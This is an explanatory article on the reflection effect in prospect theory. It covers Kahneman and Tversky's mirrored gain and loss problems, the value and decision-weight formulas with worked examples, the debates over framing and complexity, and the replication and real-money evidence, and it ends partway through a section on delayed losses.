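# The reflection effect in prospect theory

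## The experiments that revealed the effect

The reflection effect is the tendency of most people to prefer the safer option when the possible outcomes are gains, but the riskier one when the same amounts are losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in their article *Prospect Theory* (1979), where they argued that the standard economic theory of choice under risk does not describe how people actually choose, and proposed their own theory. Kahneman later illustrated the effect for general readers with a simple pair of problems in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

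One problem offers a choice between getting $900 for sure and a 90% chance of getting $1,000. The other offers a choice between losing $900 for sure and a 90% chance of losing $1,000. Most people choose the sure amount for gains and the gamble for losses. An option's expected value is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Both options in the first problem have an expected value of $900 (0.90 × $1,000 for the gamble), and both in the second have an expected value of −$900, so expected value gives no reason for either preference.

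A person is risk averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, and risk seeking if they prefer the gamble. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with stated probabilities. In the 1979 article's notation, (4,000, .80) means an 80% chance of 4,000 and otherwise nothing, (3,000) means 3,000 for certain, and a minus sign marks a loss.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

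Economists already had an explanation for caution about gains. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average utility of their final outcomes. "Final" matters here: utility attaches to the total wealth the agent ends up with, whatever the route. For an agent with wealth *w* and utility function *u*, the utility of a prospect that yields x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on is

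p₁u(w + x₁) + p₂u(w + x₂) + … + pₙu(w + xₙ).

In most applications, economists also assume that *u* is concave, so each further unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. In this theory, concavity is equivalent to risk aversion.

In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli imagined a poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, and asked whether he would value it at 10,000. Suppose the man owns 2,500 ducats and his utility is the square root of his wealth. If the ticket loses, he still has 2,500 ducats, with a utility of 50. If it wins, he has 22,500, with a utility of 150. The average utility is 100, the same as the utility of owning 10,000 ducats outright. He would therefore sell the ticket for 7,500 ducats, well under its expected value of 10,000. That 7,500 is his certainty equivalent, the sure amount he values exactly as much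 as the gamble.

If the same man starts with 22,500 ducats and faces an even chance of losing 20,000, he will again end up with either 2,500 or 22,500. His average utility is still 100, so he would pay up to 12,500 ducats to avoid an expected loss of 10,000. Concave utility for wealth therefore makes him cautious about losses as well as gains. It explains the popular answer to Kahneman's question about winning $900 but predicts the opposite of the popular answer to the question about losing $900.

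### The four mirrored problems

Kahneman recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that he and Tversky spent many days making up choices between simple gambles and checking their own intuitive preferences against the rules of rational choice. They then gave the problems to students and university faculty in questionnaires. The choices were all hypothetical, with amounts in Israeli pounds. The median family's net income was then about 3,000 pounds a month, so in a typical problem, people imagined gaining or losing a month's income or more.

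Respondents answered anonymously and read in the instructions that there was no correct answer. Each booklet held at most about a dozen problems. The order of the problems varied between booklets, and each problem came in two versions with the left and right options swapped. Kahneman and Tversky also gave some of the problems to groups in Stockholm and Michigan and found essentially the same pattern. The published problems are selected illustrations, but they reported seeing every effect in several problems with other amounts and probabilities.

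Kahneman and Tversky knew that using imaginary money was the main weakness of their method, but they argued that the alternatives had serious faults too. Field data allow only crude tests, because nobody can measure the probabilities and utilities properly, and laboratory gambles for real money tend to involve small stakes and many nearly identical repetitions. Hypothetical questions work if people usually know how they would behave and have no reason to hide it. This is a fair argument for stakes of this size, which an experimenter could hardly pay out to every winner, let alone collect from the losers. Still, the original evidence rests on what people thought they would do, and only later experiments tested the effect with real money.

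Kahneman and Tversky tested for reflection by taking four choices between gains and replacing every gain with a loss of the same size. In the table, everyone who did not choose the larger, less likely amount chose the smaller, more likely one. A prime marks the loss version of a problem.

| Problem | Respondents to each version | Larger, less likely amount | Smaller, likelier amount | Chose the larger amount as a gain | Chose the larger amount as a loss |
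|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3′ | 95 | 4,000 at .80 | 3,000 for certain | 20% | 92% |
| 4 and 4′ | 95 | 4,000 at .20 | 3,000 at .25 | 65% | 42% |
| 7 and 7′ | 66 | 6,000 at .45 | 3,000 at .90 | 14% | 92% |
| 8 and 8′ | 66 | 6,000 at .001 | 3,000 at .002 | 73% | 30% |

In all four pairs, the majority preference reversed when gains became losses. Problem 3 is the most striking because most people chose the option with the worse expected value in both versions. The gamble on 4,000 has an expected value of 3,200, yet 80% chose the sure 3,000. In the mirror problem, the gamble has an expected loss of 3,200, yet 92% chose it over a sure loss of 3,000.

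The evidence is weaker for Problem 4. Kahneman and Tversky marked each majority that was statistically significant at the 1% level, and the only unmarked majority in the set is the 58% who preferred the smaller, likelier loss in Problem 4′. In a group of 95, that is a split of about 55 to 40, which chance could easily produce. The table therefore contains three firm reversals and a fourth in the expected direction. Its percentages also describe groups, so they don't show how many individuals reversed their preference. Kahneman and Tversky reported how many people gave the majority answer to both problems in another pair in the article, but they gave no such figure for the mirrored pairs.

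Problem 7 shows that the reversal occurs even when neither option is certain. A 90% chance of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000 both have an expected value of 2,700. When the amounts were gains, 86% of respondents preferred the 90% chance, but when they were losses, 92% preferred the 45% chance.

Preferences were the opposite when the probabilities were tiny. In Problem 8 most people chose the larger, rarer gain, and in its mirror most chose the smaller, likelier loss. Preferences switched between gains and losses in all four pairs, with caution about gains and boldness about losses when the probabilities were substantial. Later writers call the full set of attitudes the fourfold pattern: risk aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses. But Oliver (2018), in *Your money and your life*, calls the whole pattern the "reflection effect".

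### Why a dislike of variance cannot explain it

Problem 4 is Problem 3 with both probabilities divided by four. For gains, this change moved the majority from the 3,000 to the 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the shift to the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to certain outcomes over merely probable ones. An older and simpler possible explanation was that people like a high expected value and dislike variance, the spread of the possible outcomes around that value.

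This works quite well for gains. The sure 3,000 has no spread, while the 80% chance of 4,000 has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1,600. A cautious person might well give up 200 in expected value to avoid that spread. After the cut, the standard deviations are 1,600 for the chance of 4,000 and about 1,300 for the chance of 3,000. This difference is small, so the higher expected value of the 4,000 option can determine the choice.

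The loss version rules out this explanation. A sure loss of 3,000 has a better expected value than an 80% chance of losing 4,000, and no variance, so anyone who likes high expected value and low variance would choose it. Only 8% of respondents did, so people cannot have a general taste for certainty. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that certainty makes gains more attractive and losses more painful, which leads people to be cautious with gains and take risks with losses. But preferences also reverse in Problem 7, where neither option is certain, so certainty cannot be the whole cause. Their theory therefore adds a curved scale of value for gains and losses.

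### Earlier observations

Kahneman and Tversky credited the economist Harry Markowitz with noticing risk seeking among losses before they did. In 1952, Markowitz had asked acquaintances to choose between a one-in-ten chance of some amount and a sure tenth of it. According to Scholten and Read's *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, people preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents, but a sure $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. Their preferences reversed for losses. They would rather lose 10 cents for sure than run a one-in-ten risk of losing $1, but would rather run a one-in-ten risk of losing $10 million than lose $1 million for sure.

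Markowitz's informal survey found a reflection at each size of stake. He held the probability at one in ten and found that attitudes to risk changed with the amount, whereas in Problems 7 and 8 of the 1979 study the amounts stay at 3,000 and 6,000 and attitudes change with the probability. Markowitz had also attached utility to gains and losses measured from a person's customary wealth, a step on which prospect theory depends. However, he kept the rule that people weight outcomes by their plain probabilities, and a theory with that rule cannot explain why the majority preference reverses between Problem 3 and Problem 4.

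Williams had come closer to testing the shift itself. His subjects were indifferent between nothing and a bet with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. The bet has an expected value of +30, so they wanted compensation for the risk. Subtracting 100 from every outcome turns this into a choice between a sure loss of 100 and a gamble on losing either 200 or nothing. The same subjects were indifferent between these options when the chance of losing 200 was as high as 80%. The subtraction therefore produced a large drop in the chance of the better outcome that they required, from 65% to 20%. The comparison is not a pure reflection, since a bet that mixes a gain with a loss also involves loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

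### The same final amounts, described differently

Kahneman and Tversky used another pair of problems in the 1979 article, similar to the mirrored pairs, to make a different point. They gave each problem to a separate group.

In Problem 11, 70 people imagined they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned. They then chose between a 50% chance of winning another 1,000 and a sure gain of 500, and 84% chose the sure gain.

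In Problem 12, a group of 68 people imagined that they had received 2,000. They then chose between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. This time 69% took the gamble.

The two problems are identical once the bonus is added to the outcomes. In both, the sure option leaves a person 1,500 better off than before the experiment, and the gamble leaves the person either 1,000 or 2,000 better off, with even chances. Respondents evidently ignored the bonus because it was common to both options. They compared changes from the position they had just been told they were in. That position was their reference point, the level from which people judge outcomes as gains or losses.

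This is a more serious problem for expected utility theory than risk seeking over losses. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated it with a choice between a total wealth of $100,000 and an even chance of owning $95,000 or $105,000. If only final wealth matters, a person's current wealth should not affect the choice. The responses to Problem 12 suggest that someone who now has $95,000 would take the certain $100,000, while someone who now has $105,000 would gamble.

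Reflection and reframing are easy to confuse because people are cautious about gains and bold about losses in both. Reflection changes what people can end up with. Someone who starts with 10,000 pounds will finish with 10,000, 13,000 or 14,000 in Problem 3, but with 10,000, 7,000 or 6,000 in Problem 3′. Reframing keeps the final outcomes the same and changes only the point from which people view them.

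The best-known reframing problem appears in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of 152 respondents preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A different group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and 78% preferred a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths to the certain death of 400. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the inconsistency to a framing effect combined with opposite attitudes to risk in gains and losses. The wording determines whether people see a gain or a loss, and they tend to avoid risk when they see a gain and seek it when they see a loss.

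Teaching material, such as Collins's *The reflection effect*, often uses the disease problem to illustrate reflection, and the same confusion of framing with reflection has appeared in academic journals. In *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects*, Fagley (1993) corrected a published article that had labelled framing effects as reflection effects, and added that the evidence for both was more variable than readers might suppose.

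Outcomes can be reframed without words. *Risky choice framing by experience* (Kühberger, 2021) describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a reliable four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Every bird had the same options, but all the possible outcomes were gains relative to an expectation of one pellet and losses relative to an expectation of seven. The birds' choices shifted with their expectations, much as people's choices shift with wording.

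Problems 11 and 12 are stronger evidence than Problems 3 and 3′ against the idea that people care only about final wealth. A person who cared only about final wealth could still take the sure gain in Problem 3 and the gamble in Problem 3′ if their utility curve happened to change curvature at exactly their current wealth. But no utility curve for wealth can produce opposite preferences in Problems 11 and 12, because both problems offer the same options in terms of final wealth.

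## How prospect theory produces the reversal

The answers to Problems 11 and 12 depended on gains and losses rather than final wealth, so Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory on gains and losses. They split a choice into two phases. In the first, called editing, a person simplifies the options. In the second, the person gives each simplified option an overall value and picks the option with the highest value.

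Reflection depends on coding, the editing step in which people register each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to their reference point. People also cancel whatever the options have in common, such as the bonus in Problems 11 and 12.

Problem 10 shows the same cancelling with probabilities. It describes a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending in the first stage with nothing. Players who reach the second stage get their choice of a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they must choose before the game begins. Over the whole game, the options are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, the same as in Problem 4, where most people chose the 4,000. Yet 78% of the 141 people who answered Problem 10 chose the 3,000. They apparently ignored the shared first stage and treated the 3,000 as a sure gain.

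### The value function

Prospect theory's value function, *v*, assigns a subjective value to each gain or loss, with *v*(0) = 0 at the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky based its shape on perception. People can more easily tell a 3-degree change in room temperature from a 6-degree change than a 13-degree change from a 16-degree change. They proposed that money works the same way, so the difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 seems larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200. They expected the same for losses, unless the larger loss would be intolerable.

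This diminishing sensitivity makes the value function concave for gains and convex for losses. If a second 1,000 adds less value than the first, an even chance of gaining 2,000 is worth less than a sure 1,000, which favours taking the sure gain. Similarly, if losing a second 1,000 hurts less than losing the first, an even chance of losing 2,000 is less bad than a sure loss of 1,000, which favours the gamble.

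The 1979 article gave no formula for the curve. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this one:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β set the curvature, and a value of 1 would give a straight line. The multiplier λ is the extra weight on losses. To estimate them, Tversky and Kahneman paid 25 graduate students a flat $25 each to attend three one-hour sessions, where the students chose between gambles and lists of sure amounts. From these choices, the researchers calculated a certainty equivalent for each gamble. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, a slight curve, and the median λ was 2.25.

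### Decision weights

Prospect theory multiplies the value of each outcome, *v*(*x*), by a decision weight, *w*(*p*), which can be larger or smaller than the outcome's probability *p*. A gamble with a single non-zero outcome *x* therefore has the value *w*(*p*)*v*(*x*). Decision weights are not beliefs about probability, since someone can know that an outcome has a 90% chance and still give it less than 90% of the weight of a certain outcome.

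For gains, the 1992 formula is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The formula for losses, w⁻, is the same with δ in place of γ. A parameter of 1 would leave probabilities undistorted, but the median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

Tversky and Kahneman again explained this shape by diminishing sensitivity, this time as probabilities move away from two boundaries, impossibility and certainty. Ten extra percentage points matter more when they raise a probability from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, than from 30% to 40%. The steep drop in weight just below certainty accounts for the certainty effect.

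### The $900 problem in numbers

These formulas are enough to work through Kahneman's choice between $900 for sure and a 90% chance of $1,000. For gains:

- The sure $900 has a value of 900^0.88 ≈ 398.
- The value of $1,000 is 1,000^0.88 ≈ 437, and the decision weight for a 90% chance is about 0.712. The gamble scores 0.712 × 437 ≈ 311.

The sure amount scores 87 points more than the gamble. If the probability had kept its full weight of 0.90, the gamble would have scored about 393, only 5 points less than the sure amount. The curve accounts for those 5 points, and the decision weight accounts for the other 82.

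For losses:

- The sure loss of $900 has a value of −2.25 × 398 ≈ −895.
- The loss of $1,000 has a value of about −982, and the decision weight for a 90% chance of a loss is about 0.775. The gamble scores 0.775 × −982 ≈ −761.

The gamble now has the better score. With undistorted probabilities, it would have scored about −884, only slightly better than −895. In both versions, the person treats a 90% chance as if it were considerably lower, which makes a likely gain less attractive and a likely loss less frightening.

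The value function can convert these scores back into dollars. The chance of winning $1,000 is worth a sure gain of about $680, and the chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as a sure loss of about $750. Relative to the stakes, these figures are close to the students' answers for $200 gambles. Their median certainty equivalent was a gain of $131 for a 90% chance of winning $200, and a loss of $155 for a 90% chance of losing $200.

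### Why loss aversion is a separate matter

The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both scores in the loss problem, so it does not change their ranking, and neither would any other positive factor. Without the 2.25, the sure loss would score −398 and the gamble −338, so the gamble would still rank higher. Loss aversion makes both options more unpleasant, but it does not cause reflection.

Loss aversion does matter when one bet can lead to either a gain or a loss. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, students wanted a median prize of $61 to accept an even chance of losing $25, and $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. In another problem, they compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with a bet that could lose $50. They wanted the second bet's prize to be $62 larger to make up for the extra $30 of possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to the fixed amounts,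 so that every outcome was a gain. The students now wanted only $29 more to make up for a $30 cut in the smaller prize, so they no longer gave the $30 difference double weight.

### Unlikely gains and losses

Decision weights have the opposite effect when the probability is small. Take a choice between $50 for sure and a 5% chance of $1,000, which have the same expected value. The 5% chance has a decision weight of about 0.132 as a gain and 0.111 as a loss, more than twice the probability in both cases. The table compares the scores with those from the $900 problem.

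| Choice | Sure option | Gamble | Gamble if probabilities were undistorted | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $900, or a 90% chance of gaining $1,000 | 398 | 311 | 393 | Sure gain |
| Lose $900, or a 90% chance of losing $1,000 | −895 | −761 | −884 | Gamble |
| Gain $50, or a 5% chance of gaining $1,000 | 31 | 57 | 22 | Gamble |
| Lose $50, or a 5% chance of losing $1,000 | −70 | −109 | −49 | Sure loss |

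These four results are called the fourfold pattern. When the outcomes are likely, the curve and the weights affect risk-taking in the same direction. When they are unlikely, the two have opposite effects, and the effect of the weights is larger. If people used undistorted probabilities, the curve alone would make them risk-averse for every gain and risk-seeking for every loss, and nobody would prefer the 5% chance of $1,000 to a certain $50.

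Kahneman and Tversky had found this preference for long shots in Problem 14, where 72% of 72 respondents chose a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 over a sure gain of 5. The choice resembles buying a lottery ticket. Problem 14′ turned the amounts into losses, and 83% of 72 respondents chose to lose 5 for certain, which resembles paying a premium to insure against a disaster. The curvature of the value function favors the sure gain in the first problem and the gamble in the second, so the majorities must have given the one-in-a-thousand chance more than a thousandth of the weight of a certainty.

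The 1992 experiment tested the pattern more thoroughly, with 28 gambles on gains and 28 on losses. When the probability was 50% or more, 88% of choices about gains were risk averse and 87% of choices about losses were risk seeking. When it was 10% or less, 78% of choices about gains were risk seeking and 80% of choices about losses were risk averse. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. The formulas are least reliable for chances as remote as those in Problem 14. Tversky and Kahneman found that the formulas fit well between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may either greatly overweight a tiny probability or ignore it altogether.

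### Evidence for the curve

The decision weights explain much of the reversal in these calculations, but Kahneman and Tversky had also tested for a curved value function. In Problem 13, 68 people chose between a 25% chance of 6,000 and a gamble that split the prize, with a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000. Both options have an expected value of 1,500, and 82% chose the split prize. In the loss version, Problem 13′, 70% of 64 people preferred the 25% chance of losing 6,000.

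In the 1979 theory, each of these outcomes has the same decision weight because each has a probability of 25%. The weight cancels, and the two majorities imply that

v(6,000) < v(4,000) + v(2,000), and v(−6,000) > v(−4,000) + v(−2,000).

A function that is concave for gains and convex for losses satisfies both conditions, while one made of two straight lines meeting at zero satisfies neither.

This argument is weaker under the 1992 theory. The original theory weighted each probability separately, so it could give a dominated option a higher value than the option that dominated it. An option is dominated if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every outcome level and a better chance of reaching some. Kahneman and Tversky had assumed that people would notice obviously dominated options and discard them during editing. In 1992 they solved the problem by applying the weighting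 function to the chance of doing at least as well as a given gain, or at least as badly as a given loss. Each outcome's weight is then the difference between two of these weighted chances.

For the split prize in Problem 13, the 4,000 still has a weight of w⁺(0.25), or about 0.29, but the 2,000 has a weight of w⁺(0.50) − w⁺(0.25), only about 0.13, so the weights no longer cancel. With the median estimates from 1992, the single prize scores about 614 and the split prize about 534, so the formulas predict the choice that only 18% of people made. They also predict the wrong majority in Problem 13′. Matching both majorities with the same weights would require exponents below about 0.63 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which make the value function much more curved than 0.88 does.

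Problems 13 and 13′ still fit a curved value function, but they don't support the particular curve in the worked examples. The median estimates are best understood as a summary of 25 students' choices in one set of gambles. The shares of the reversal due to the curve and to the weights depend on those estimates.

### When reflection is exact

Suppose gains and losses have the same exponent and the same weighting function. Replacing every gain with an equal loss then multiplies each prospect's score by −λ. In any pair, the prospect that scored higher now scores lower, so the preference reverses.

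In the 1992 study, the median exponents for gains and losses were equal but the weighting parameters differed, and Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that their theory does not imply perfect reflection. They estimated that a sure gain of $100 is as good as a 71% chance of winning $200, while a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. If the chance is 67% in both cases, a person prefers the sure gain, because the gamble would need a 71% chance to match it. The person also prefers the sure loss, because a 67% chance of losing $200 is worse than the 64% chance that would match it. So someone who is risk averse for likely gains and risk seeking for likely losses does not reverse this particular choice.

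### Do people like the risk, or find it hard to value?

Prospect theory can describe people's choices correctly without settling why they make them. People may really feel differently about risk when they face a loss, or they may find gambles hard to value and use shortcuts that happen to produce the same pattern.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each held $25 and 10 that held nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box, opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 in this example. The boxes are the same in both versions, but the mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

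The main experiment had 184 online participants, who valued both the lotteries and their mirrors in random order. They chose between the boxes and a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps, and had a one-in-five chance of receiving the result of one of their choices. The lotteries gave a 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% chance of gaining or losing $25. On average, people undervalued mirrors of likely gains and overvalued mirrors of unlikely ones, and made the opposite errors for losses. This fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who showed prospect theory's patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that such patterns are largely mistakes, from which we can learn little about people's tastes for risk.

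Uri Simonsohn disputed this on the blog Data Colada, using analyses he did with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. They found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. Across Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In earlier studies by other researchers, the figure was about 3%.

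Confusion matters because random answers on a price list can look like the fourfold pattern. A 10% chance of $25 has an expected value of $2.50, near the bottom of the list, so someone who picks a row at random will probably overvalue it. The same person will probably undervalue a 90% chance. This problem affects any experiment that uses price lists, including the one from 1992. It cannot explain the original reflection results, because random choices between two options split evenly, and 92% of people gambled in Problem 3′. Wu also ran an experiment with choices between two options. According to Data Colada, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Only about half took the lottery with a 10% chance, though.

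In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, average valuations of mirrors still differed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the difference was highly significant in every task. He also objected to using the comprehension questions as a test of confusion, because they were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before continuing and made far fewer errors as they went on. Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* adds that careless answers and crude shortcuts are what the mirrors were meant to detect.

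The median and the mean measure different things here. Many people who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gambles and mirrors are equally difficult for everyone. But those who got them wrong mostly erred in the same direction, and a few comprehension errors at the start don't explain why.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepted that riskless choices can show these patterns but denied that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had derived the value function from general features of perception, such as the response to temperature, so they had reason to expect similar patterns without risk. They had also written in 1979 that the theory's departures from expected utility theory must lead to unacceptable consequences, including inconsistent choices. Wakker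 argues that complexity helps explain the value function and the decision weights rather than replacing them. Oprea partly agrees, since he describes his work as supporting one long-standing interpretation of prospect theory, not as rejecting the theory. Researchers still dispute how much of the pattern would survive if people found gambles easy to value.

In larger experiments with more than 4,000 participants, reported in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared risky choices with similar riskless ones and checked whether people realised that the riskless tasks involved no risk. They studied caution about small stakes and the common ratio effect, which is the shift in preference between Problems 3 and 4. Both patterns were strong in the risky tasks, but in the riskless tasks they became much weaker once the researchers had dealt with confusion about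 whether those tasks involved risk. Neither pattern is reflection itself, but prospect theory attributes the common ratio effect to the same underweighting of likely outcomes that mainly explains the choices in the $900 problem.

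## How well the effect holds up

In the summer of 2019, an international team tested 4,098 people in 19 countries on 17 of the 20 problems from the 1979 article. They scaled the amounts to household incomes in each country, so that 3,000 again stood for about a month's income. Participants answered all 17 online, in random order, and the money was again imaginary.

The team then compared the answers to pairs of problems, such as Problem 3 and its mirror, and counted an effect as replicated if the answers differed significantly and in the same direction as in 1979. With data from all countries combined, 12 of the 13 comparisons replicated. Ten of the 13 replicated in every country, and the other three tested reflection. Across the five reflection pairs and 19 countries, the replication rate was 73%.

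| 1979 problems | Choice, as gains or as losses | Countries where it replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3′ | 4,000 at .80, or 3,000 for certain | 19 (100%) |
| 7 and 7′ | 6,000 at .45, or 3,000 at .90 | 19 (100%) |
| 8 and 8′ | 6,000 at .001, or 3,000 at .002 | 16 (84%) |
| 14 and 14′ | 5,000 at .001, or 5 for certain | 12 (63%) |
| 4 and 4′ | 4,000 at .20, or 3,000 at .25 | 3 (16%) |

The effect held in every country for the two pairs with large probabilities, including the pair in which neither option is certain. The three weaker pairs involve chances of 25% or less. In two of them, the chances are tiny, so the fourfold pattern predicts that people will take risks for gains and avoid them for losses. But small probabilities do not always weaken the effect. Problems 13 and 13′, which are also mirror images and use chances of 25%, replicated in every country. The team counted them as a test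 of diminishing sensitivity to amounts rather than of reflection.

In the Problem 4 pair, about 51% of people chose the 4,000 both when it was a gain and when it was a loss. The researchers replied that there was no preference to reflect. That is a reasonable defence of the effect, but it gives less support to the 1979 data, in which most people had preferred the 4,000 gain. An even split can also occur when many individuals have firm preferences in opposite directions.

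The results also depended on how the team recruited people. About a quarter of the participants came from a paid online panel, and the rest were unpaid volunteers. All 13 comparisons replicated among the volunteers, but among the paid participants the Problem 4 pair went the opposite way and the Problem 14 pair showed no significant difference. The Problem 4 pair replicated only in Australia, mainland China and Hong Kong, which had no paid participants. Since the mix of paid and unpaid people varied between countries, the researchers could not easily separate the effect of recruitment from the effect of country.

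The team also found that 77% of the effects it measured in individual countries were weaker than the 1979 originals.

### Hypothetical and real money

The team used hypothetical money partly because other studies had found that real payments had little effect on people's answers. Laury and Holt (2005), in *Further Reflections on Prospect Theory*, had reason to doubt that finding, because people in their earlier experiments became much more cautious as real stakes rose, but not as hypothetical stakes rose.

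One test of reflection gave people ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In the loss version, the safer lottery could lose $4.00 or $3.20, and the riskier one could lose $7.70 or $0.20. The chance of the worse outcome rose by ten percentage points per row, from zero in the first row to 90% in the last. Someone guided only by expected value would choose the riskier lottery in the first five rows and the safer one in the last five. More than five safe choices therefore indicate risk aversion, and fewer than five indicate risk seeking. The gain version used the same amounts as gains, and five safe choices again indicated risk neutrality.

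To make real losses possible, Laury and Holt first had participants in the real-money sessions earn money in another task, where they made an average of $43. Those in the hypothetical sessions received a fixed $45 that their choices could not change. Everyone completed both menus.

With hypothetical payoffs, the most common pattern was to be risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, which 26% of people were. Only 13% showed this pattern when payoffs were real, and it was then most common to be risk averse for both gains and losses.

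With real money, people still made more safe choices for gains than for losses, averaging 5.9 and 5.2 respectively, a statistically significant difference. They were less cautious about losses, but on average they were close to risk neutral and did not seek risk. The median estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 predict seven safe choices for gains and four for losses.

Laury and Holt also multiplied all the amounts by 15, making the worst possible loss $115.50. Reflection fell to 19% with hypothetical payoffs and 9% with real ones, but each group had only 32 people, so the difference is between six people and three. The real-money participants had also earned about $140 beforehand, while the hypothetical group had not earned any large sums. When another 32 people made the same hypothetical choices after earning an average of $132 in real money, 9% reflected, the same as in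 the real-money group. The high-stakes sessions therefore cannot show whether real payoffs or earlier earnings reduced reflection. The low-stakes comparison is more convincing because both groups had about the same amount of money and more people took part.

These percentages also depend on how one classifies people who made exactly five safe choices. They may have been risk neutral, or too slightly risk averse or risk seeking for the menu to detect. Laury and Holt tried the classification most favourable to prospect theory, counting anyone neutral about gains as risk averse and anyone neutral about losses as risk seeking. This made reflection the most common pattern in every condition. At low stakes, the rate was 63% with hypothetical payoffs and 45% with real ones. At high stakes, the corresponding rates were 44% and 56%, so real money no longer reduced reflection. But this method counts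 people who are neutral about both gains and losses as showing reflection.

The menus also left out choices between a sure amount and a gamble, which had produced the most striking result in 1979. Only the first row contained certain outcomes, and both of its options were certain. Without a sure option to set against a gamble, the certainty effect can do little to strengthen the reversal. This may explain part of the difference from Problem 3, but Problem 7 has no sure option either, and its result replicated in all 19 countries.

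Earlier experiments by Camerer and by Battalio and colleagues had found reflection rates of around 50% with real money. In those experiments, one option was typically a sure amount. Another difference, which Laury and Holt pointed out, is that the earlier researchers gave people a larger initial sum in the loss version, so that the possible final amounts were the same in both versions. That makes the comparison a test of reframing, like Problems 11 and 12, and the larger sum may itself have encouraged people to gamble.

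Other experiments with real losses give mixed results. Laury and Holt describe a market experiment by Myagkov and Plott in which most people sought risk over losses at first but did so less as they gained experience. In a study by Laury and McInnes, about two-thirds of people made the cautious choice to buy fairly priced insurance against a loss with a probability close to one-half. But Oliver cites a study by Schoemaker in which people were risk averse for gains and slightly risk seeking for losses, whether or not they were playing for money.

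### Majorities and individuals

The 1979 percentages don't show how many individuals reversed their preference. If 60% of a group choose the safer gain and 60% choose the riskier loss, anywhere from 20% to 60% of the group could have done both. The actual share can be found only by recording the same people's choices in both versions.

Hershey and Schoemaker looked for reflection in 25 pairs of hypothetical gambles soon after the 1979 article appeared. According to Oliver's review, the results were significantly consistent with the effect in only seven pairs. But most of the gambles were unlike Problem 3. The only experiment that used a probability close to 80% produced strong reflection.

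Baucells and Villasís combined the individual results of several earlier studies that used medium probabilities, including Laury and Holt's. They found that 47% of people were risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. In their own experiment, the figure was just under half.

A rate of about half could mean that only half the population reflects, or that more people reflect but answer inconsistently. Someone who is cautious about gains and bold about losses, but chooses against that preference one time in five, will show the full pattern only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so a single test will often misclassify them.

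Baucells and Villasís questioned the same people on two occasions to measure this inconsistency, and 63% of them changed their responses. After allowing for random error, they estimated that 72% had underlying preferences that fit the reflection effect. Most of the others were risk averse for both gains and losses. The 72% estimate depends on their statistical model of how people make errors, whereas the figure of just under half is a direct count. By either measure, a substantial minority do not show the effect.

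### Larger stakes and delayed losses

People may take more risks with money they have just won than with money they regard as their own. To make this less likely, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2005), in *Reflections on Gains and Losses*, had students in the loss groups earn between about $33 and $100 in a quiz, then return several months later to make choices that could lose them some or all of it. In a questionnaire, 59% of them agreed that losing the money would be very painful because it was theirs.

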